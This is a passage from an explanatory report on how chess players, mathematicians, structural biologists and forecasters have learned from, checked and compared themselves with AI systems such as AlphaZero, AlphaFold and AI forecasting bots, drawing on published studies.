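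Here it is a weakness, because the pawn no longer shelters Black's king. A few moves later, White's queen is in the centre and Black attacks it by moving a knight out of a bishop's way. White ignores the threat, takes the knight with a pawn, and gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White has no immediate checkmate and continues developing pieces. White stands better with Black's pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

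The blogger on Lichess doubts that the grandmasters lacked a concept here. Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness, and Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea isn't new. A player could have considered the bishop move but rejected it because they missed the queen sacrifice at the end of the line, which would be a failure of calculation.

This explains well why the grandmasters missed moves in the first phase. It explains their improvement less well, because nobody gets much better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions. They could, however, have learned which unpromising moves deserve a long calculation. Perhaps a concept is no more than that at this level, but it's hard to distinguish from the general lesson about strange moves. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero to two out of four.

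Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. In another puzzle, White quietly repositions the queen and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers describe both puzzles as improving the pieces in preparation for an unconventional sacrifice, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also examined how the direction relates to named concepts, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links narrow the subject down but don't provide a rule anyone could apply. The grandmasters were given a well-chosen set of examples instead of the engine's reason.

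### Human concepts fade in the deeper layers

Translating the numbers inside AlphaZero's network into terms players already use might explain its moves. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human concepts can be read accurately from the network, although it was trained without human games.

An engine's internal representations seem to get harder to translate into human concepts close to its final decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a different engine, an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. They took positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure advanced square, and tested whether simple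 statistical probes could recognise each concept from the network's activations. Their most accurate probe, which adapted Schut and colleagues' method, was right up to about 85 percent of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 percent of the time by the fifteenth layer. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes "alien" in its deeper layers. Another possible explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used a fact, such as that a knight is well placed, it may not need to keep that fact in readable form. A probe shows what information is available at a layer, so it could miss how the network used that fact earlier.

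Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on it, and the best method's score fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They take this as a sign that the engine had memorised patterns, but some of the loss may come from the probes, which were not trained on shuffled positions either.

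A teacher who wants to explain an engine's move in familiar terms will most easily find concepts that match those terms in the neural network's earliest layers, which are furthest from the output that selects the move.

### Playing against computers and asking them for feedback

Very few players will ever study puzzles based on concepts found inside an AI. Most learn from engines by playing against them or by using them to check their own games afterwards, and two large studies measured how much that helps.

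Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap as a natural experiment, with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Western and Soviet players had developed in parallel before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. On average, access to a chess computer raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, which increases the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 percent.

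That gain is small, but it is an average over everyone in a region, including people who never used a chess computer. The benefit went to players who were weaker than the best machine on sale at the time, and it was larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Western players also improved more in their games with White. This suggests the computers were responsible, because early models always opened the same way with White, so people usually gave them Black and played White themselves. However, the difference between the colours was too small to be conclusive.

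Players with access to the machines also became slightly worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win, because the machines they practised against rarely made the careless mistakes that people make.

Riedl and Bogert's *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024, since revised) observed actual use of AI, whereas Gaessler and Piezunka knew only who could have bought a computer. On the free site Lichess, any player can ask the engine Stockfish to grade a finished game move by move. The site shows whether somebody requested an analysis but not who, so Riedl and Bogert used 403,010 games against practice bots, where the person asking was almost certainly the human player. They followed about 52,000 people through up to 50 such games each.

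Players asked for feedback after 21 percent of their wins and 11 percent of their losses. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to look at games they had lost. Each analysed loss was associated with slightly more accurate play later, and each analysed win with slightly less. These differences were tiny (0.05 points each, on a scale where the average game scores 88) and cancelled out overall.

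Players who study their defeats are probably more motivated in other ways too. Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation using two factors that affect how often people request an analysis: whether a player had already discovered the feature, and how many games everyone else analysed that day, a rough sign of how well the service was running. After this correction, even the benefit of studying losses disappeared. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much by other means.

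There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on that zero. Keen players discover features sooner, so the first of the two measures may still reflect the motivation it was meant to remove. The average player took less than two months to play fifty games, which is a short time to get better at chess. Most of the players were also at ordinary club level or weaker, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who work with an engine all day.

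Riedl and Bogert also report that AI feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players, because strong players gain more from each analysis. But that comparison does not correct for motivation. If feedback has no effect of its own, the stronger players would have pulled ahead without it.

Their evidence on variety is better. They compared the openings people played in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the site, and sorted the updates by whether the release notes contained the word "analysis". Variety fell after updates that involved the analysis feature and rose after the others. The sorting method is crude, but the result agrees with the convergence on a few corner patterns in Go.

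Weaker players gained most in the 1980s study, while stronger players gained most in the Lichess study. This may be because the machines served different purposes. Owners of chess computers played against them, so they had to think about every move. A player can skim a graded game in a minute, and what they gain from it depends on the work they put in afterwards. The machine's playing strength is also no longer a limit.

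### Mathematicians rework a counterexample

Mathematicians usually want to know why a result is true, whereas a chess player can win with a move she doesn't understand, and in 2026 some mathematicians began to rework AI results to find out why they hold. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that move every point of a space using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it can't do so with distant points either, and another polynomial map will undo it. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, gives a computer-checked verification. The counterexample is also quick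 to check by hand, but a huge number of terms cancel for no visible reason. The day after the announcement, Terence Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He rebuilt the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, so three distant points land in the same place. As long as the two factors have no root in common, a small change can't turn one of these splittings into another, so neighbouring points stay apart. The last step is to cut out a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao could verify by calculation that such a slice exists, but he had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) explains which combinations of variables appear in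 the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

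## How structural biologists changed their work after AlphaFold

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape without explaining it, much as a chess engine suggests a move without giving a reason. But biologists who doubt a prediction can test it in the laboratory, where they had already been determining protein shapes for decades. Once the predictions were available, they had to decide which experiments were still worth the money.

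The modellers who competed with AlphaFold2 at the CASP14 contest in 2020 had less choice about changing their work, because the program had taken over their task. Some had spent their careers making small improvements to predictions. "I was in shock," said Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who works on structure prediction, in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a Quanta Magazine article reprinted by Fudan University. Hill and Stein recount that John Moult, who founded the contest, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

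After the first version of AlphaFold won the 2018 CASP contest, prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists, according to a 2024 study by Gabriel Cavalli that Hill and Stein cite. After CASP14, DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and other groups built on it. By 2024, all the most successful methods in the contest relied on AlphaFold2's predictions, according to *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024).

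Nobody had outperformed the experimenters, but anyone could now get a good approximation to their product for almost nothing.

### How laboratories determine a structure

A team must first make the protein, usually by putting its gene into another organism, and then purify it. In X-ray crystallography, the team grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it and records a pattern of spots. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), the team freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, combines hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map and fits the atoms into the map.

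Determining a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein. Many attempts fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that a large American programme, which ran from 2000 to 2017, produced structures for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected. Journals require scientists to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so it is a fairly complete record of successful experiments.

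Crystallographers also face a mathematical difficulty called the phase problem. A crystal repeats the same arrangement of molecules over and over, so they can write the density of its electrons as a sum of waves. Along one direction, leaving out a constant, the density at position x is

ρ(x) = F₁ cos(2πx − φ₁) + F₂ cos(4πx − φ₂) + F₃ cos(6πx − φ₃) + …

Here x is a fraction of the repeating unit. Each spot on the detector corresponds to one wave, and its brightness gives the wave's height, F. But the detector doesn't record the phase, φ, which is how far the wave is shifted sideways.

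The phases matter a great deal. Two waves of height 1 with phases of zero add up to a peak of 2 at x = 0, where an atom might sit. If each wave shifts by half its own wavelength, they add up to a trough of −2 there, yet the detector shows the same two spots.

Crystallographers can recover the phases through experimental phasing, which uses extra measurements, for example of how certain atoms in the crystal scatter X-rays. The more common method, molecular replacement, is usually faster and less expensive. It takes approximate phases from the known structure of a similar protein. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30 percent of their amino-acid sequence. Before AlphaFold, teams that had no such structure often had to use experimental phasing.

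### How far to trust a confidence score

In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. A year later the free database held more than 200 million. Each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for every amino acid in the chain. The score is AlphaFold's estimate of how well the distances between nearby atoms would agree with an experiment. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, and 70 is the usual minimum for relying on the path of the protein's backbone.

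Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked these scores against experimental structures. They measured how far one carbon atom in each residue was from its experimental position:

| Confidence score | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

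AlphaFold's confidence score is therefore a useful guide, but even residues with very high scores can be out of place. In a protein of 300 residues that all score above 90, about 30 on average would be off by more than 2 Å. Experimental structures of the same protein also differ somewhat, because the protein can pack into different crystals, but the median difference was only 0.3 Å.

Whether an error of 1 Å matters depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for a protein's distant evolutionary relatives can tolerate it, since such relatives often differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. It is usually too large for a chemist fitting a drug into a protein's pocket, because a bond between two carbon atoms is only about 1.5 Å long.

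Terwilliger and colleagues also compared the side chains in 102 predictions with experimental density maps. Side chains are the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work. Among residues with a confidence score above 70, 20 percent of the side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7 percent were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 percent.

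Of the 733 residues that scientists had singled out as important in their papers on these proteins, AlphaFold got 53 clearly wrong, again 7 percent. Its true error rate may be higher, because the researchers kept only proteins for which a method starting from AlphaFold's predictions had produced a good map.

A confidence score also applies to only one shape, but many proteins change shape as they work. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found in their review that AlphaFold often predicts alternative folds inaccurately or not at all. AlphaFold2 also doesn't account for a drug or other small molecule attached to the protein. A biologist with good reason to trust a predicted shape may therefore still need an experiment to learn what the protein looks like with a drug bound to it.

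### How a prediction enters an experiment

Crystallographers quickly realised that a prediction could stand in for the missing relative in molecular replacement. They typically proceed as follows:

1. They delete the unreliable parts of the prediction, usually residues that score below 70. Software converts the other scores into estimates of how precisely it knows each atom's position, so that doubtful atoms count for less.
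2. If the protein has several compact parts with flexible links between them, they may split the model. AlphaFold also estimates the error in each residue's position relative to every other residue, which helps show where to cut.
3. A program tries the model in many orientations and positions within the crystal's repeating unit. For each one it calculates the spots that the crystal would produce, and it keeps the placement that best matches the measured spots.
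4. The program calculates phases from the placed model and combines them with the measured wave heights, which gives a first map of the electron density.
5. The crystallographers, or their software, correct the model where it disagrees with the map, calculate better phases and repeat.

*Activity and Crystal Structure of the Adherent-Invasive Escherichia coli Tle3/Tli3 T6SS Effector/Immunity* describes how one team used this method to revive a stalled project on a bacterial toxin and the protein that neutralises it. The predictions scored above 80 overall, but the team removed some badly predicted loops. The first search placed four copies of the toxin in the crystal. After refining those, the team found three more. They then located the neutralising protein beside two of the toxins and used the toxin and its neutralising protein as a pattern to find the remaining pairs. The final model contained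 eight pairs.

To check such a model, crystallographers compare the wave heights it implies with the measured ones:

R = Σ|F_measured − F_model| / ΣF_measured

They set aside some of the spots and never use them to improve the model. R for those spots, called R-free, measures how well the model fits data it has not been adjusted to match. For the toxin it was 26.8 percent, which is reasonable for a fairly blurry data set.

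The phases in step 4 come partly from the prediction, so the first map may resemble the prediction even where the prediction is wrong. But the wave heights come from the real protein and can reveal the mistake. Terwilliger and colleagues show this for one protein. They built its map from an AlphaFold prediction, without using the published structure. Where a side chain differed between the prediction and the published structure, the map matched the published structure.

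In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger's group tested how often molecular replacement works with AlphaFold predictions. They used 215 recent structures that other scientists had solved by experimental phasing, presumably because no suitable related structure was available. AlphaFold models could be placed correctly in 208 of the crystals, and automatic refinement produced a high-quality structure for 87 percent, according to *AlphaFold two years on*.

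Keegan and colleagues repeated the exercise with 406 newer structures. They solved 349, or 86 percent, with AlphaFold2 models that were either unmodified or only trimmed. After they split the models further and tried other programs, only 3 percent remained unsolved. Many of the hardest cases were proteins with few known relatives or with long, coiled helices.

These tests probably overstate what a laboratory can expect with a new protein. Keegan and colleagues recognised a correct solution by comparing it with the published structure, which a team working on an unsolved protein doesn't have. All the crystals had also produced data good enough for someone to solve the structure. And some of the original scientists may have chosen experimental phasing for a reason other than getting a first map, such as locating metal ions. Still, the success rate is so high that AlphaFold has clearly removed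 most of the need for experimental phasing to get that map.

Crystallographers quickly adopted AlphaFold predictions as starting models for molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative than for proteins with one. Hill and Stein found that this gap had shrunk to less than 10 points by early 2024. When scientists named the starting model they used for a protein without a solved relative, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

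Crystallographers, like Go professionals, changed their methods, but they can keep using AlphaFold as they work. Go professionals had to absorb what they learned from KataGo because they play without it.

### More structures of familiar proteins

Several research groups have used the Protein Data Bank to find out whether AlphaFold also changed what laboratories study. Besides Hill and Stein and Mohnen and Gans, they include Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, and Jerry Qian, whose 2026 working paper Hill and Stein summarise. Their designs differ in ways that affect the answers:

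| Study | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein, on experiments | The whole field before and after July 2021 | Number of deposited structures |
| Hill and Stein, on other research | Proteins without and with an earlier experimental structure | Papers on anything but the structure |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with more and less reliable predictions | Deposits of several kinds |
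| Sun and colleagues | The field after the release and its own earlier trend | Share of projects on new groups of proteins |
| Qian | Very well-predicted proteins and others in the same narrow class | Which proteins experimenters choose |

Hill and Stein found that experiments continued at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release, based on 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Laboratories had collected the data for over 60 percent of the latest deposits after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by about one point, while the usual spread between proteins is more than ten.

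A likely reason for the steady numbers is that most of these experiments were follow-ups on proteins that already had a structure. In Mohnen and Gans' data, follow-ups made up 88.5 percent of deposits between 2017 and 2025. A free prediction of the basic shape competes directly with only the other 11.5 percent. A follow-up may show the protein in another state or with a drug attached, and for that the prediction is mainly a convenient starting point.

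Mohnen and Gans measured the effect protein by protein. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and calculated how much of each one AlphaFold had predicted usefully:

coverage = residues scoring at least 70 / all residues

They then tested whether deposits had risen more for proteins with high coverage, allowing for protein size, earlier popularity and several other traits that might have affected the trend. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised a protein's total deposits by 41 percent and its follow-up deposits by 64 percent.

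Those headline figures describe an extreme comparison, because average coverage is 87 percent and very few proteins have none at all. Typical proteins in the top and bottom quarters of coverage differed by 14 percent in total deposits and 21 percent in follow-ups.

These percentages are also relative, so they would rise if laboratories moved effort from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, even if the total stayed flat. They therefore don't contradict Hill and Stein. The follow-up effect became statistically clear only in 2023 and was still growing in 2025, after Hill and Stein's data end.

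Most of the extra work was of a kind AlphaFold2 can't replace. Follow-ups that showed a new state of a protein or a relevant molecule bound to it rose by 98 percent for fully covered proteins. Cryo-EM deposits rose by 68 percent, while the increase in X-ray structures was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Predictions can serve as starting models for molecular replacement, an X-ray method, but most crystallographers already had the solved structure of a related protein to start from. Cryo-EM teams, who use predictions to interpret their maps, may have had more to gain.

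Qian, by contrast, found that within narrow classes of proteins, experimenters moved away from those whose AlphaFold predictions had average confidence scores above 90, especially where few other scientists needed the structure. Such a shift could easily disappear in Hill and Stein's field-wide average. A prediction that scores above 90 throughout is also a much better substitute for an experiment than one that just passes Mohnen and Gans' threshold of 70. Mohnen and Gans note that the decline Qian found was in X-ray work, where their own estimate was also weakest.

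### Whether AlphaFold led laboratories to new proteins

The sharpest disagreement is about unexplored proteins. Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures, and estimated a 31 percent fall for fully covered proteins. The first structures that laboratories did produce tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. Deposits that were the first in their family of similar sequences fell by 49 percent, and structures with a new kind of fold fell by 62 percent.

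Sun and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank. They grouped proteins that shared at least 70 percent of their sequence, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued.

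The change occurred mainly among proteins with confident predictions, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused it. It was also concentrated in papers citing AlphaFold. These papers studied 38 percent more novel proteins than others, but this comparison is weaker evidence because a team studying an unfamiliar protein has more reason to use AlphaFold. The same problem affects Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which found a strong association between using AlphaFold2 and producing novel structures.

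The two groups may disagree partly because they treat the earlier decline differently. Suppose laboratories solved 10, 9, 8 and 7 new well-predicted proteins in the four years before the release, then 7 in each of the next four, and solved 5 new badly predicted proteins in all eight years. The yearly average for well-predicted proteins fell from 8.5 to 7 while the average for badly predicted ones stayed at 5, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that AlphaFold discouraged new work. But if the earlier decline had continued, laboratories would have solved only 6, 5, 4 and 3 well-predicted proteins, so a comparison with that trend would suggest that AlphaFold encouraged new work.

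When Mohnen and Gans analysed the data as if AlphaFold2 had come out in 2016, first structures of well-predicted proteins still appeared to fall. They accept that part of the drop began before the actual release, though another of their checks showed no difference in the years just before it.

The studies' different definitions probably contribute too. Sun and colleagues count a protein that shares 60 percent of its sequence with a solved one as novel, but Mohnen and Gans don't count it as the first in its family because their cutoff is 50 percent. Laboratories that used predictions to move on to fairly close relatives of solved proteins could therefore look adventurous in the first study and cautious in the second. Mohnen and Gans also include only proteins that were in a curated database before 2017, so their figures leave out newly discovered ones.

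Neither result settles whether AlphaFold encouraged or discouraged work on new proteins. A percentage can't keep falling at a constant rate forever, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories reopening after the pandemic may have affected the timing. The evidence that AlphaFold encouraged more detailed work on familiar proteins is much stronger.

Laboratories' choice of proteins matters for future prediction programs because developers train them on experimental structures. Mohnen and Gans warn that laboratories have little reason to consider how much studying a protein unlike those already solved would improve the next program. If laboratories avoid such proteins, later programs may get better at the kinds of protein they already predict well and stay weak on the rest.

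### Other biologists turned to neglected proteins

Scientists who use structures but don't determine them had an easier decision, because predictions gave them structures they could rarely get before. Hill and Stein compared 546,646 proteins, 8 percent of which had an experimental structure when AlphaFold2 came out. The release added far more information about the other 92 percent. Research on those proteins, excluding papers about their structures, rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on proteins that already had structures, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

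The measured shift towards unsolved proteins is only relative. Hill and Stein's regression implies that the yearly number of papers linked to solved proteins fell by about 39 percent after 2021, while the number for unsolved proteins fell by about 29 percent. The most likely explanation for both declines is that the database's curators take years to add recent papers. If they add work on obscure proteins sooner, some of the measured shift is an artefact.

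Other evidence suggests that much of the shift toward previously unsolved proteins is real. Papers about these proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers about solved ones. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in a different collection of papers. Among papers that relied on structural information, the share about genes with no experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher by 2025 than they would have expected from papers that didn't rely on it.

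Hill and Stein give an example from research on fertilisation. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. An AlphaFold prediction drew attention to Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team suspected that Tmem81 formed a complex with two other sperm proteins and that Bouncer recognised the complex, and then confirmed this with experiments.

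Early drug research has shown no comparable shift. Hill and Stein found no clear increase in tests of potential drugs against proteins with previously unsolved structures, although their estimate is imprecise and companies don't publish much of this work. A drug developer needs to know whether a protein contributes to a disease, and the protein's shape alone doesn't show this.

### Necessary tests or old habits

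Terwilliger and colleagues think experimenters should treat predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and verify the details that matter. Many crystallographers agree, including Read, Baker and colleagues in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (2023). Both groups have a professional interest in experiments, and Terwilliger's team includes developers of widely used software for solving structures. But anyone can check the density maps and see that some predicted side chains are misplaced.

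Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may simply prefer to keep doing experiments, since they spent years learning to determine structures this way and many have secure jobs. If so, some of the new structures would add little to AlphaFold's free predictions.

Leading journals still publish experimental structures at the same rate as before AlphaFold. Hill and Stein take this as a sign that the work remains valuable, but it is weak evidence because the referees are often structural biologists.

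The steady confidence scores of the proteins that laboratories choose don't necessarily show that scientists are choosing out of habit. Scientists trying to complement AlphaFold might be expected to pick proteins it predicts badly, but low scores often mark stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape, and an experiment wouldn't reveal one there either.

Mohnen and Gans found a large rise in deposits showing proteins in new states or with bound molecules, which supports the view that experimenters are looking for what the predictions lack. Follow-up deposits for fully covered proteins rose by 248 percent at companies, compared with 72 percent at academic laboratories. This also supports that view, because companies have less reason than tenured professors to pay for experiments out of habit. But companies started from a very small base, and the difference between the two groups could be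 due to chance.

Other figures fit the habit explanation better. Follow-ups rose by 138 percent among laboratories that had already worked on the same protein, compared with 58 percent among newcomers to it. Deposits that confirmed a known structure rose by 176 percent, more than any other kind. Some of these may be worthwhile checks before a company or another laboratory relies on a structure, while others may exist because AlphaFold made them easy to produce.

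Most of the continued work probably has a scientific purpose, because much of it answers questions that AlphaFold2 doesn't address. That could change as programs improve. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, already predicts proteins together with drugs and other molecules. ISTA's *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold* describes how a team led by Alex Bronstein uses experimental data to guide AlphaFold's predictions, so that they can capture a protein's movements as well as a single shape.

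## How forecasters judged whether AI had caught up

Forecasters can't run an experiment to check a prediction, as structural biologists can, and it takes many resolved questions to show which of two good forecasters is better. So when AI systems came close to the best human forecasters in 2026, people argued mostly about how to compare the two.

The humans in these comparisons are mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the name after running large forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s. The main dispute began on 16 July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's own benchmark.

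### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. ForecastBench converts the score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), which gives that person 50 and a perfect forecaster 100.

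Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, entrants normally also see the market's probability, or "price", from ten days before the forecasts are due. Epoch AI points out that no model can have learned the outcomes in training, because they haven't happened yet.

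Superforecasters have taken part only once, when 39 of them answered a set of questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems have since answered different ones, so the institute has to correct for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, traced the correction through the benchmark's code. On a market question, the institute subtracts the Brier score that the market itself earned with its price on the due date. Of the superforecasters' 90 market questions, 57 have resolved. They averaged 0.0830 on those and the market averaged 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of

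0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

The minus sign means they beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them. Dataset and market questions count equally in the overall score, although the superforecasters have 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 market ones.

### The parity announcement

The superforecasters still narrowly led the institute's table in July 2026. The best AI entry came from the company Cassi AI. Its program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

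When the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether Cassi's program was as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap in accuracy at least this large about 41 percent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the programs were as accurate as the superforecasters, because a small enough sample would give a high p-value for almost any two forecasters.

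Cassi's program was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions and ranks newcomers after about ten days.

The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical link between those forecasts and newer questions becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings could change as more questions resolve. It considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

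In April, the superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The company also noted that four DeepMind models had passed the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but three had fallen back within weeks. It was reasonable to call that noise at the time, but noise is a poor explanation for 17 entries in July.

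By August the market scores were 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The superforecasters' score had fallen by almost five points although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus found that the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions when it calculates the index, and newer questions had been harder. The superforecasters' adjusted score was still −0.0173, so the drop doesn't mean that they had got worse.

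### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment replied eight days after the announcement in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed. The superforecasters had also hardly updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals. On average, about eight people answered each question, whereas the company uses at least 16 for a basic order.

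The design favours the humans partly because the superforecasters' score comes from their group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, thought it unfair to compare that median with a single model. Cassi's program avoids this disadvantage by combining several models.

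A contest in which both sides make new forecasts is a better test. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run six such contests between its professional forecasters, or pros, and AI bots. In the spring 2026 contest, ten pros answered 99 questions that the bots also answered, and the bots couldn't see the pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten pros into one team and the ten best bots into another.

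On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the pros is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving 49 percent to an outcome to which the pros gave 60. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8 percent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the pros? |
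|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer result on 1 December, with a p-value of 0.935, which means a difference of that size would be unsurprising between equal teams.

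In spring the pros came closer to the truth than the bots on 64 percent of the questions, according to Metaculus, which would be unlikely if each side had an even chance of winning each one. The averages hide this pattern because the pros usually won by a little, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual pros have done better against the bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

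The frozen baseline was a good reason to distrust the July figures, but new human forecasts led to nearly the same conclusion. The complaint about teamwork is unresolved, because a Metaculus "team" only combines separate forecasts. Pros who argued with each other before answering might still clearly beat the bots. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

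### Which questions the benchmark asks

Good Judgment also objects to the questions because its clients ask about new political crises and other situations with little data, whereas a program that can look up thousands of past values has an advantage on dataset questions. It considers some market questions to be effectively dataset questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

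Dominus found that some market questions make it easier to beat the market, so the mix of questions could distort the comparison. Forecasters do best relative to the market when its price is near 50 percent, and about half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100. But the superforecasters' own questions gave them no advantage. Adjusting for the difference in mix changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

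That check sorts questions by price, so it can't show whether AI is weaker on unfamiliar political events. Metaculus provides a little evidence, since its staff write questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries. In spring, the bots beat the pros by 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer, but lost by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. That roughly fits the idea that AI does best with numbers, but there were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the split.

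AI seems to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. It is also too early to score 2026 systems on events a decade away. Good Judgment can fairly argue for human forecasters on both kinds of question, but the Metaculus results make it hard to claim a large human lead on ordinary short-term ones.

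### Many attempts, and the market's price

ForecastBench tests so many AI systems that one could reach the top by luck. This objection was already common in February 2026 among respondents to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent who wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

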